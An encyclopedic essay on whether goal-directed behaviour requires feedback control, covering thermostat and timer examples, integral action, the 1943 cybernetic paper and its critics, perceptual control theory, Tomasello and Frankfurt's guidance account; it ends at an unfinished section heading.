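# Closed-loop goal guidance in philosophy of action and control theory

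## What feedback control is, and the question it raises about goals

In closed-loop goal guidance, a system repeatedly measures its situation, compares the measurement with its goal and uses the difference to correct what it does next. Engineers call this feedback control, and control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies it. Since the 1940s philosophers have argued about whether a system must work this way to be directed at a goal, or whether it need only have the goal in mind, or only behave as if it did.

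Suppose two adjacent rooms have identical heaters. In one, a timer switches the heater on every morning at a fixed power, which the installer chose because it brings the room to 20 degrees Celsius on an ordinary day. In the other, a thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts the heater's power according to the gap between that reading and 20 degrees, which somebody has set on its dial. On an ordinary day both rooms reach about 20 degrees, so a visitor could not tell from the temperature alone which room has the thermostat. If somebody then opens a window in each room, the thermostat raises its heater's power, while the heater on the timer stays at its fixed power and its room gets cold.

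Unlike the timer heater's output, the thermostat's output depends on the result of its earlier output. That difference might be what makes a system goal-directed, or it might only make the thermostat better at reaching a goal that both heaters serve, or it might just help a visitor tell them apart.

### The parts of a control system

The plant is what the controller acts on, together with the device it uses to do so, here the room and its heater. The controller issues a command, here the heater's power. It compares its measurement with the reference value, or set point, and the error is the reference value minus the measured value. A disturbance is an outside influence, such as the open window or a cold night, that would change the temperature if nothing compensated for it.

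Control is closed-loop when measurements of the result alter later commands. It is open-loop when the controller issues commands without measuring the result. Bernhardsson (2020), in *Introduction to Control*, describes this as "make a plan and execute it". Feedforward is a more refined way of planning, in which the controller computes its command from a prediction, or from a measurement of the disturbance itself, without waiting for the controlled variable to change. For example, a heater with a thermometer on the outside wall could turn itself up when the night got cold, before the room lost any warmth. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, give the example of a power station, where the daily cycle of demand is so well known that the boiler can be signalled before each rise.

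Feedback control is much older than the word "feedback", which dates only from 1920. Bechhoefer's *Historical Introduction* traces the practice to Ktesibios, a Greek working in Alexandria in the third century BC, who steadied a water clock with a float that let in more water whenever the level fell. James Watt added a speed governor to the steam engine in the late 1780s.

### The heaters in numbers

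Let y be the temperature of the room, u the heater's command, expressed as the degrees of warmth it produces, and d the disturbance, also in degrees. Then

y = u + d

This model leaves out time and assumes the room responds at once. The timer heater always has u = 20, so the room is at 20 degrees when there is no disturbance. With the window open, d = −5 and the room is at 15 degrees, so the disturbance lowers the temperature by the full 5 degrees.

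For the thermostat, take the simplest rule, proportional feedback, in which the command is a fixed multiple of the error. The multiple is the gain. With a gain of 9 the rule is u = 9(20 − y), and putting that into the equation for the room gives

y = 9(20 − y) + d
10y = 180 + d
y = 18 + d/10

With feedback, the room settles at 18 degrees when the window is shut and 17.5 when it is open. This half-degree drop is a tenth of what it would be without feedback. In general, feedback reduces the effect of a disturbance to 1/(1 + gain) of its original size, so a higher gain, meaning a stronger response to error, leaves a smaller effect.

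On the ordinary day, though, the thermostat does worse than the timer, by two degrees. The reason is that its command is nothing but nine times the error. If the error were zero the heater would be off. To hold the room at 18 the heater has to supply 18 degrees of warmth, and it takes a standing error of 2 to produce that command. For any cold spell weaker than about 2.2 degrees the timer heater actually gets closer to 20. A common remedy, according to Franklin and colleagues, is to shift the reference value until the output comes out right. Here that means turning the dial to about 22.2, after which the room sits at 20 undisturbed and at 19.5 with the window open. (The number in the controller is then no longer the temperature that anybody wants, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to read a system's goal straight off its set point.)

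Feedback also protects against faults in the plant. Suppose the heater ages and gives only nine-tenths of its original heat. The room controlled by the timer drops from 20 degrees to 18, while the room controlled by the thermostat drops from 18 to 17.8. Franklin and colleagues do the same kind of calculation for a car's cruise control with a loop gain of 100. A hill that slows an open-loop car by 5 miles an hour slows a closed-loop one by about a twentieth of a mile an hour.

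The thermostat's rule does not include the disturbance d, so the controller needs no information about windows and would respond in the same way to a cold night or a failing heater. Cziko's *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives the example of cruise control, which holds a car's speed against hills, headwinds, a heavy trailer or a fouled spark plug but cannot distinguish between them because it measures only speed. This is a large part of why feedback is attractive as an account of purpose, since a system that keeps to its end despite disturbances nobody specified in advance looks much more purposeful than one with a fixed set of prepared responses.

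Feedback protects only what the sensor measures. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes how one of its authors had new ovens fitted on the other side of the wall from the thermostat, and now the study gets cold whenever the ovens are on. The same chapter retells a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap. His feedback loop controlled the reading but not the temperature of the batch, which was about to explode.

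### Removing the last of the error, and what correction costs

A controller can remove the standing error by keeping a running total of past errors. Suppose that at each reading the thermostat adds half the current error to its last command. The room is at its target of 20, with a command of 20, when a window opens and the temperature drops to 15. The error is 5, so the command rises to 22.5 and the room to 17.5. The error is now 2.5, so the command rises to 23.75 and the room to 18.75. The command keeps climbing towards 25 and the temperature towards 20. The command stops changing only when the error is zero, and it then stays at 25 because the total still includes the earlier errors.

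Engineers call this integral action. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) prove that if the command and the error both settle to constant values, the error must be zero. Any other value would keep changing the total, so the command could not have settled. The proof assumes that a steady state exists, but not that the plant is simple or linear. Control theorists sometimes describe the stored total as the controller's internal model of the disturbance, a description that matters to the question of what such a system represents.

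The assumption of a steady state can fail when readings are delayed. If the thermostat adds the whole error at each step instead of half, the room reaches the target in one step with fresh readings. With readings that are one step old, the same rule never settles. The room goes through 15, 15, 20, 25, 25, 20 and back to 15, over and over, because when it reaches 20 the thermostat is still responding to the earlier cold reading. Too strong a correction can also keep the room from settling, even when the readings are fresh. If the thermostat adds 2.1 times the error, a room that is 5 degrees too cold becomes 5.5 too warm, then about 6 too cold, and the swings keep growing.

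Real plants have lags, so a gain that seems safe in a simple calculation may be far too high in practice. Åström and Murray simulate a plant that responds slowly to commands. Proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave standing errors of 50, 33 and 17 per cent, with more oscillation each time. At a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable, so the thermostat's gain of 9 would be too high for it. Too high a gain also makes a public-address system squeal when sound from the loudspeakers re-enters the microphone, and early steam governors were notorious for making the engine "hunt" up and down around the right speed. Feedback also brings sensor noise into the system, a drawback that Åström and Hägglund (2020) list alongside instability in *PID Control*.

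Open-loop control has neither of these problems. Household thermostats have a mild version of the first. Most have no proportional rule and switch the furnace fully on a little below the set point and off a little above it, so the temperature cycles slightly around the set point.

### Representing a goal, using feedback, and comparing the two

The thermostat meets three conditions that are easy to mistake for one: it represents its goal, it uses feedback, and it compares the feedback with the represented goal. It meets the first assuming that a dial setting counts as an inner state that stands for the outcome the system is to bring about and helps produce the behaviour. Other systems meet some of these conditions but not all.

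| | Uses feedback | Uses no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Represents the goal** | Thermostat | Planned throw |
| **Does not represent the goal** | Ball settling in a bowl | Heater on a timer |

Somebody who tosses a crumpled page at a waste-paper bin aims at the bin but cannot correct the page's path once it is in the air. Philosophers call an action ballistic when it cannot be corrected after it has begun, whether because it is too fast or for some other reason. Such an action may still involve elaborate planning. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) observes that throwing a stone at a moving target requires foreseeing the paths of both the target and the stone. Hardly anyone would deny that the thrower has a goal, so the throw is the obvious difficulty for the idea that goals require feedback.

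A ball in a rounded bowl, by contrast, returns to the lowest point even though nothing in the ball or the bowl stands for that point. When pushed up the side, it rolls back, overshoots, and rocks until it comes to rest at the bottom. The further it is from the bottom, the harder the slope pushes it back, much as the proportional thermostat heats harder in a colder room.

Whether the ball uses feedback depends on how strictly one defines the word. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of Åström and Murray's opening chapter, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems, connected so that each influences the other. Antsaklis (2011), in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*, can imagine feedback in physical processes that settle to an equilibrium, even before there was life. Bechhoefer's criteria are stricter. He requires a feedback loop to have two parts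 that make physical sense as separate systems, one of which measures first and responds afterwards. The ball's position and velocity affect each other, but they are both properties of one ball, and nothing in the bowl acts as a controller. By that test the ball is merely a coupled system. But Bechhoefer calls his criteria heuristic, and "feedback loop" a theoretical construct that we impose on a system, so the ball's place in the grid is provisional. It is still a useful case, particularly as an objection to views based only on behaviour.

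The timer heater counts as an open-loop system that doesn't represent its goal only because of how the example describes it. The heater stores some hours and a power level. The installer had 20 degrees in mind, but that temperature isn't stored anywhere in the machine. The open-loop cruise control in Franklin and colleagues' chapter, by contrast, divides the driver's chosen speed by ten and sets the throttle to the result. It never checks the speedometer, but it does contain a reference value, so it belongs in the same category as the planned throw. An open-loop system may therefore represent its goal or not.

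Comparison needs both a represented goal and feedback, but a system can have both without comparing them. Suppose a cook wants a roast done by eight, sets the oven to 180 degrees and leaves the kitchen. The cook has a goal and the oven has a feedback loop, but the loop compares the oven's air temperature with 180 degrees, and nothing compares the roast with the condition the cook wants. If the roast is larger than usual, it will be raw at eight, and no error signal will show this.

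### Three senses in which goals might need feedback

People who say that goal-directed systems need feedback may be making any of three claims.

One claim is about what goal-directedness is. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", meaning feedback that counteracts the error, unlike positive feedback, which adds to the signal that produced it. On a constitutive reading, the feedback loop is part of having a purpose, so a system without a loop has no purpose of its own, however reliably it gets results. A single clear case of purpose without feedback would refute this claim.

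Antsaklis says that we use feedback because we are uncertain about the plant and its surroundings. In his example, a driver could in principle hold a steady speed on a hill without feedback, but would have to know exactly where the slope began and how steep it was, have an accurate model of how the car responds to fuel, and be sure that no gust of wind was coming. He concludes that open-loop control is realistically hopeless for an inherently unstable plant, such as a vehicle that falls over when its controller is off, because the smallest mistake about the plant or its starting state grows with time. Bechhoefer reports that some would call uncertainty the only reason to use feedback. He thinks feedforward is better when there is no uncertainty, because it acts sooner and cannot destabilise the system.

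The last claim is that an observer who disturbs a system and sees it compensate has some reason to think that its behaviour is directed at the condition it restores. The visitor could tell the two rooms apart only after someone opened a window. What stays steady and what varies can also suggest which condition the behaviour is directed at. As Cziko points out, an observer who knows that a car is under speed control can predict how long a journey will take, but not how much fuel it will use, because the fuel has to vary to keep the speed the same. The inference is fallible, because the ball in the bowl also goes back when someone pushes it.

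Any system that reliably reaches its goals in an unpredictable world will very probably contain feedback, but this engineering claim does not establish the constitutive claim that having goals consists in containing feedback. The need for feedback depends on the world. If the weather never changed and nobody ever opened a window, the timer heater would get the right temperature every day and a thermostat would be a waste of money. Yet it would be strange if a spell of steady weather could give the timer heater a goal or take the thermostat's goal away. So the constitutive claim, if true, must rest on something other than the usefulness of feedback. The evidential claim does not supply that either, because a thermostat in a perfectly steady room still has its loop, though an observer may never see any sign of it.

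### Four views

Four views of goal-directed behaviour give different answers to the constitutive question.

On the cybernetic view, behaviour is purposeful when a system uses its error to correct it. *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces this view to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, held in a 1978 essay that a movement is an action when it is under the agent's guidance as it unfolds, whatever caused it. On the causal view, best known from a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson, a movement is an action because the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. In later versions, an intention also continues to guide the movement it has started. On the behavioural view, goal-directedness is a pattern in what a system does, chiefly reaching the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances, regardless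 of the machinery inside.

The four disagree about whether and when feedback must act, and about whether the system must represent its goal. They also disagree about what distinguishes goal-directed behaviour, which occurs and adjusts because it leads to the goal, from behaviour that is merely goal-consistent, like that of the timer heater on an ordinary day.

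## The cybernetic view: purpose is behaviour corrected by error

The cybernetic view goes back to a seven-page paper published in 1943 by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Many scientists then distrusted talk of purpose, largely because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. The three men thought purpose too useful to give up, and proposed to treat it as a kind of behaviour that an observer could find in a machine as readily as in an animal.

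### A classification of behaviour

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" examines what goes into an object and what comes out, and ignores how the object works inside. It defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Because this definition covers almost everything, the paper divides behaviour into classes.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, and the paper also counts a soaring bird as passive because the energy it controls stays outside it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and random otherwise. The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

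Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if it uses feedback. Some feedback behaviour also involves prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, but a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which requires predicting one path. Shooting with a bow requires higher-order predictions. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, they think, because it can judge only distance from the strength of a smell. They suggest that part of the gap between people and other mammals may lie in how many predictions people can combine.

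"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" bases its definition of purposeful behaviour on the words "may be interpreted", which the paper admits are vague. Its defence starts from voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects that result, and does not command particular muscles to contract in a particular order. The paper calls the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact", so in this case at least, an observer's interpretation can be right or wrong.

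Only some machines count as purposeful. Designers deliberately give a roulette wheel no purpose. A clockmaker has a purpose, but the clock's hands don't move towards a final condition. A gun serves whoever fires it, but it fires equally well at random. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful, because reaching the target is part of how it operates.

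The word "intrinsically" has caused disagreement. Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished purposes that belong to a thing itself from those that a maker or user gives it, and somebody in a navy chose the torpedo's target. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, complains that the 1943 definition leaves no way to draw this distinction. But Rosenblueth and his co-authors seem to mean only that the torpedo's own operation is directed at the target, whoever chose it. A soldier carrying out somebody else's order is still aiming at something. The cybernetic view answers the question of whether a system is now directed at a goal, which seems separate from the question of where the goal came from.

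### The hand that overshoots

Wiener and Bigelow had noticed that machines with negative feedback sometimes overshoot, overcorrect and swing more widely each time, like the thermostat that adds 2.1 times its error. In a recollection that Nahas quotes, Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same when they tried to pick up a pencil, and Rosenblueth answered at once that they did. Doctors called the condition purpose tremor and often found it in people with an injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

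"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes a patient who shows no obvious trouble at rest. When she tries to carry a glass of water to her mouth, her hand swings in wider and wider arcs as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms of purposeful movement.

The case is decent evidence that carrying a glass normally involves feedback. A movement that followed a fixed plan might miss the mouth, but it is hard to see why it would swing back and forth with growing force as it got near. The case fits less well with the claim that purpose consists in feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues explain that badly damped feedback turns from negative to positive at some frequencies, so that each correction adds to the error. If purposeful behaviour had to be controlled by negative feedback, the patient's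 would stop being purposeful just as the glass neared her lips. Yet she is trying to drink the whole time, and their statement that "the purpose will not be fulfilled" implies that she has one. A defender could reply that her nervous system is still organised to oppose the error and that poor damping defeats it. That seems right, but it places the purpose in the system's organisation, which their method was supposed to ignore.

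### Purposeful behaviour without feedback

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but directly afterwards it describes some that has none, because no signals from the goal modify the behaviour in its course. A snake may strike at a frog, or a frog at a fly, so fast that nerve impulses from the eye could not reach the muscles in time to change the movement. Similarly, someone may set a machine that cannot detect light to run into a luminous object.

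One sentence in the paper seems meant to connect the two passages: if a goal is to be attained, "some signals from the goal are necessary ...". The snake meets this condition because it sees the frog before it strikes. Nahas reads the paper as saying that a signal from the goal starts any purposeful behaviour, but that feedback continues to modify only teleological behaviour.

This reading lets the snake's strike count as purposive, but it changes the claim. A glimpse of the frog before the strike isn't feedback, because no effect of the strike returns to alter it. Calling the gap between the snake's head and the frog an error that the snake measures once doesn't make the strike closed-loop. A catapult crew also measures a gap once when it paces out the distance to a wall before firing, and that is plainly open-loop control. "Purpose requires feedback" has become "purpose requires some information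 about the goal", which hardly anybody in the dispute would deny.

The blind machine is harder to count as purposeful, because no signal from the light ever reaches it; somebody else saw the light and aimed the machine. If a signal to that person is enough, it should also be enough for a gun that somebody has pointed, and for the heater on a timer, whose installer knew how the room behaved. If it is not enough, the machine is not purposeful. One could also consider behaviour over a longer period, so that a snake that misses corrects its next strike. Whether correction between attempts counts is a general question about fast movements, but even if it does, a machine that makes only one run has no next attempt to correct.

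So the paper contains two notions of purpose. It defines teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which is fairly exact and excludes the snake's strike. Purposeful behaviour includes the strike, but the paper calls its definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless".

According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held that feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise, but that the essence of such a process is an evolved program that starts and guides it. Okasha finds Mayr's reliance on a genetic program questionable, but Mayr's point about precision fits the 1943 text rather well. Rosenblueth and his co-authors say that continuous feedback makes behaviour "more effective", especially when the goal moves, and that comparison makes sense only if the less effective behaviour also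 has a goal.

### Taylor's objections and the car

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) examined the paper's definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He noted that, under the 1943 definition of behaviour, a perfectly static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. According to Nahas, Taylor also pointed out that the definition of a goal would make a roulette wheel purposeful if somebody added a weight to it, since the wheel would then tend towards a particular final position. A clock that happened to break down at midnight on the first of January would also count as purposeful, because its final condition would correlate exactly with the new year.

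Taylor also thought the definition misidentified goals. A torpedo's goal, if it has one, is to destroy the ship, and the ship is only the thing it has to hit. He doubted that anyone could identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year, without Bigelow. They accepted that the weighted roulette wheel was purposeful. Nahas notes that they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the wheel and a compass needle as examples. This is consistent, but it loses much of the contrast that made the torpedo interesting, because a compass needle returns to north for much the same reason as a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl.

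Their main argument was that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", without speculation about the structure of the thing that acts. Suppose a car follows a man down a road, clearly in order to run him over. They asked what difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human driver or mechanical sense organs and controls steered it. If the car turns when he turns and speeds up when he runs, an observer has the same grounds for attributing a purpose to it in either case.

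The example shows that it would be arbitrary to give the human-driven car a purpose and deny one to the other merely because its parts are metal. It is less effective at showing that behaviour determines what the purpose is. Until the moment of impact, a driver who meant to frighten the man, or to return the wallet he had dropped, could pursue him in the same way. The murderous purpose is already included in the description of the case. How people recognise a thing also differs from what makes it the thing it is, a distinction that Okasha uses against a later behavioural definition of goal-directedness. Observers may have only behaviour as evidence and still be guessing about something internal.

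In his rejoinder, Taylor argued that an agent acts purposefully when it desires some future state of affairs, believes that a course of behaviour will help to bring it about, and behaves accordingly. He meant "belief" broadly. A man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor added that people needn't watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are. This is an objection to defining purpose by what an observer can see. It leaves open whether the inner states that people know about in this way belong to a feedback loop, and a cybernetician could say that they do.

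### Missing goals and multiple goals

People look for things that do not exist. King Arthur's knights searched in earnest for the Holy Grail, even if there was no such cup. On the 1943 account, signals from the goal direct purposeful behaviour, but a cup that does not exist cannot send signals. This was one of Taylor's objections, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler took it up again in 1959.

The difficulty is older than cybernetics. Nahas finds it in the work of Ralph Barton Perry, one of Wiener's teachers at Harvard, who in 1918 discussed someone hunting for a pin. The person isn't looking for any particular pin and can keep hunting even if there is no pin in the room.

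The problem affects even the thermostat. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 15, it receives a signal from the room's current temperature but none from the goal, because the room is not yet at 20 degrees. "Signals from the goal" suits a torpedo chasing a noisy ship, because there the goal seems to be an object that is already present. Near the end of their paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow use a better formula, the difference between the present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". But a final state that has not come about cannot take part in a comparison, so something that already exists has to stand in for it. An analysis restricted to inputs and outputs has no place for such a stand-in.

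Perry suggested making the goal hypothetical. The hunter's behaviour is related to a pin as a key is to a lock it would fit if the lock existed. This deals with the missing pin, but it allows too many goals. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole would pounce if a mouse came out, but it might also pounce on a vole or a toy on a string, or go for a saucer of cream if somebody put one down. The cat's present state would fit all of these hypothetical locks, yet most people would say that it is waiting for a mouse.

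Scheffler raised this problem of multiple goals alongside the problem of a missing goal. Actual success doesn't settle which goal the behaviour has, either. A torpedo that reaches a ship also reaches the ship's noise, a certain patch of sea and the end of its own run, so its arrival is correlated with all of them. Further experiments could rule some of these out, for instance by moving the ship or towing a noise-maker behind it. But no such experiment can separate two conditions that always occur together or that follow from each other.

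### Can one find the feedback without knowing the purpose?

Taylor and Scheffler attacked the attempt to define purpose by feedback. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, questioned the concept of feedback itself, which he observed both sides had accepted "on more or less intuitive grounds". The cybernetic view is supposed to explain purpose by feedback, so the explanation is circular if one must already know what a system is for to say that it contains feedback.

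The simple heater model shows part of the difficulty. The room with the thermostat settled at

y = 18 + d/10

where d is the disturbance. Now imagine a room with no thermostat, a heater stuck at 18 degrees' worth of warmth, and such good insulation that only a tenth of any outside disturbance gets in. Its temperature is also y = 18 + d/10. To an observer who records only the disturbance and the resulting temperature, the rooms are identical, although one has a feedback loop and the other has thick walls. So feedback is not something that one can simply read off from inputs and outputs, at least not from these.

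Opening the box helps, but perhaps not enough. A cup of hot coffee cools at a rate roughly proportional to the gap between its temperature and the room's:

rate of change = k × (room temperature − coffee temperature)

A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature looks just like a controller. It has a reference value (room temperature), an error (the gap between the coffee's temperature and the room's), and a response that grows with the error and reduces it. If someone warms the coffee, it cools to room temperature again. Nobody thinks that the coffee aims to be at room temperature, and the natural explanation is that the gap is not really an error. But an error seems to be a gap that a system ought to close, or is there to close, so defining purpose as the correction of error already assumes purpose.

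The best way out of the circle is probably to say in purely physical terms what the parts of a loop must do. Bechhoefer's test for a feedback loop excludes the coffee, which has no separate part that measures before it responds. This partly breaks the circle, but whether it fully does so depends on whether "measures" means anything more than "is affected by", since the room affects the coffee too. At the least, a cybernetic account has to include the system's internal workings, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had wanted to avoid.

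### Moving the goal inside

Later feedback theorists also described the internal processes that guide behaviour. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), proposed that the basic unit of behaviour is a loop they called TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. They offered it as a replacement for the reflex, in which a stimulus simply sets off a response. Their best-known example is hammering a nail. The person tests whether the nail is flush with the wood. If it sticks up, she hammers and tests again. When she finds no mismatch between the nail's state and the required one, she stops and control passes to whatever comes next. Hammering itself consists of smaller units, one that lifts the hammer until it is up and one that brings it down.

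The required state is now part of the test, and the test is in the person, so the knights' search for the Grail presents no special difficulty. A knight can search without receiving any signal from the Grail. He tests whether he has found it and, if he has not, rides on and tests again, for the rest of his life if necessary.

The torpedo's error can steer it because the error has a size and a direction. The knight's "not found yet" has neither, so it keeps him searching but cannot guide his route, which must depend on something else, such as rumours and maps. A machine that shook a box at random until a ball dropped through a hole would also operate, test and exit. In both cases, feedback only determines when the behaviour should stop, which is a much weaker kind of correction than Wiener and Bigelow had in mind.

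The other main development came from William Powers, whose two-part article "A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior" opens the collection of his papers, Powers (1989), *Living Control Systems*. His theory, now known as perceptual control theory, reverses the usual picture in which perceptions cause behaviour. An organism varies its behaviour to keep its perceptions close to internal reference values. The error between reference and perception drives action, which changes the world and so changes the perception. For example, a driver on a gusty road varies her steering to keep her view of the lane nearly constant.

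Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, blamed four blunders for the failure of cybernetics to transform psychology. Three were dismissing control theory as a mere machine analogy, describing control from outside the behaving system, and misidentifying the signals when applying the model. Engineers often draw the reference value as an external input, because a human operator sets it for a machine. Psychologists who copied the diagram were liable to look for a person's goal among the stimuli. According to *The Things We Do*, when a driver engages cruise control, the car's speed at that moment "somehow becomes the system's goal or purpose". In a living thing, Powers held, another part of the same organism sets the reference.

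That other part is usually a control system too. In perceptual control theory, the output of a higher system is the reference signal of a lower one. The owner of the proportional thermostat is the higher system in this sense. The room settles at nine-tenths of the dial setting plus a tenth of the disturbance d, so if a window opens and d becomes −5, she has to turn the dial from about 22.2 to about 22.8 to keep the room at 20. Her reference stays at 20 while she changes the thermostat's. Powers stacks many such levels in *The Control of Perception*, whose chapters go up through numbered orders of control system, with transitions at the fourth order, sequences at the fifth and further levels above.

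The hierarchy answers another of Perry's complaints, that nothing in a thermostat's adjustments counts as a means. In a stack of controllers, an error at a higher level sets the reference value below it, and that value changes when it stops reducing the error. This looks quite like choosing a means to an end. But Perry thought that only an animal that learned which actions worked could have a purpose. The owner who adjusts her dial until the room feels right comes close to that, but a fixed hierarchy that never learned would not satisfy him.

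An inner reference also helps with multiple goals. Two cats might crouch in exactly the same way in front of the same hole, but one would count as a mouse-hunter because of the perception its control systems are set to bring about. There would then be a fact about which perception that is, though someone would still have to discover it. Powers devised a test for this that involves disturbing the variable one suspects the animal is controlling.

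The goal set by a controller's reference value may not be the one people expect. Suppose a torpedo compares the noise at two microphones and turns until the levels are equal. Its reference value is a difference of zero between two signals. Neither the ship nor its destruction appears in the controller, and a noisy decoy would meet that reference value just as well. Powers would accept this, since he holds that all control systems control their own perceptions, but it is harder to accept as an account of human purposes. A parent who wants her child to be safe would turn down a drug that merely made the child seem safe. A defender of the account can add a higher-level reference for not being deceived, and perhaps people do work that way, but the parent's concern still seems to be with the child.

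*Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken) presents the hierarchy as a scientific explanation of everyday notions of purpose. If it is, the reference signals may provide most of the explanation, since they allow for absent Grails and distinguish the two cats. But even without feedback during the movement, a person tossing paper at a bin can have an inner state that represents the paper's being in the bin, and a striking snake can have one that represents the frog. Defenders of the feedback theory put the goal inside the agent to rescue the theory, so they need a separate argument that the loop is still necessary.

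### Tomasello's feedback-control agents

The most prominent recent account of agency based on feedback control comes from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. His book *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) describes an agent as a system with a goal that perceives its situation, compares it with the goal and acts to reduce the difference. In his evolutionary sequence, early vertebrates were goal-directed agents, early mammals could also plan and supervise their own actions, ancestral great apes could reflect on their reasons, and humans came to regulate themselves by shared norms.

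Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, explains why such creatures exist. No organism can evolve a ready response to every contingency it might meet, so some have evolved as feedback control systems. These organisms pursue goals, make informed decisions about how best to pursue them in the current situation, and then monitor whether their behaviour is working.

This is the engineer's argument from uncertainty, applied to evolution, and it has the same limit. It explains why animals benefit from feedback, but it doesn't show that an animal without feedback would have no goals. Tomasello's description also requires more than a loop. A thermostat monitors its results, but it has only one response to them and cannot choose between ways of warming a room. By this standard, the torpedo of 1943 would be a poor agent at best. The snake might be a better one, because it can choose whether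 and when to strike, even though it cannot correct the strike.

*How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) suggests that people who want to make AI models more human-like could benefit from studying biological agents and how they evolved. Tomasello writes that the species on the line to humans used a series of "qualitatively distinct agentive architectures of ever-increasing complexity", and that humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinated through language. His advice doesn't address whether a machine with a feedback loop already has a goal. But if the architectures do differ in kind, making the torpedo's loop faster or more accurate would not make the torpedo anything like a squirrel. Its designers would have to add something that chose between goals and supervised their pursuit.

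## Frankfurt's view: action is movement under the agent's guidance

Harry Frankfurt's essay "The Problem of Action" (1978) also relies on the idea of correction. Unlike Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who asked which systems have purposes, Frankfurt asked what separates the things an agent does from the things that merely happen to it. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, illustrates the contrast with a wink and an eye twitch, and with a squirrel that jumps off a tree and one that somebody pushes. The eyelid may close the same way both times, and both squirrels end up in the air. Frankfurt answers that a person is acting if "the movements as they occur are under the person's guidance".

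### The objection to causal theories

Davidson had explained the contrast by the movement's causes. On his account, somebody who flips a switch acts intentionally if she wants to light the room, believes that flipping the switch will light it, and flips it because of that desire and belief. Frankfurt thought this account concerned the wrong period, because the desire and belief come before the movement and the theory doesn't require them to last. Causal theories, he wrote, allow the conditions that make a movement an action to lapse "at precisely the moment when the agent commences to act". Yet people are in touch with their movements the whole time they are acting. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, takes "in touch" literally, as a connection that leaves no gap in time or space between agent and action.

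The heater on a timer is a fair illustration of what Frankfurt objected to. Its installer worked out the right power once, and the heater now runs the same way whether or not the installer still pays attention to the room. If people's reasons were related to their actions only in this way, nobody would be guiding the actions while they were happening.

This objection works only against theories in which the cause has stopped operating by the time the movement begins. Causal theorists have since proposed that an intention persists and keeps guiding the movement, partly to deal with "deviant" cases in which the right mental state produces the right movement by accident. Frankfurt also argued that, on a causal theory, a person could know that she was acting only by understanding how her movement had come about, whereas people seem to know it from what is happening at the time. This second objection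 seems weaker, because people might recognise their actions by some present sign of what caused them. Similarly, a banknote is genuine because of who printed it, but shoppers recognise it by its look and feel.

### Purposive behaviour

Frankfurt starts from purposive behaviour, a class wider than action. Behaviour is purposive if it meets two conditions (Frankfurt, quoted in Di Nucci 2013, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*). It must be open to adjustments that compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with its course, and whatever explains the situation that calls for an adjustment must not also explain the adjustment.

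A room with a thermostat meets both conditions. An open window explains why the room is cold, but an explanation of why the heater then works harder has to include the thermostat. The room with thick walls and a stuck heater doesn't meet the first condition, because nothing in it adjusts, even though its temperature hardly changes.

The second condition excludes rainwater in a gutter blocked by leaves. The water rises behind the leaves and spills over them, which in a sense compensates for the blockage, but the same things, the leaves and the rain, explain both the blockage and the rise. The ball in the bowl is harder to classify. A push explains why the ball is up the side, while gravity and the slope explain why it rolls back, so the ball seems to meet the condition. Frankfurt could reply that gravity and the slope had already helped to determine where the push left the ball, and so are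 not the "independent causal mechanism" he requires. How independent the mechanism must be is about as unclear as how separate the parts of a feedback loop must be under Bechhoefer's test.

Frankfurt's definition doesn't refer to any inner state that represents a goal. It assumes that the behaviour has a course that forces can interfere with, but doesn't specify what makes a course the right one.

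### The spider

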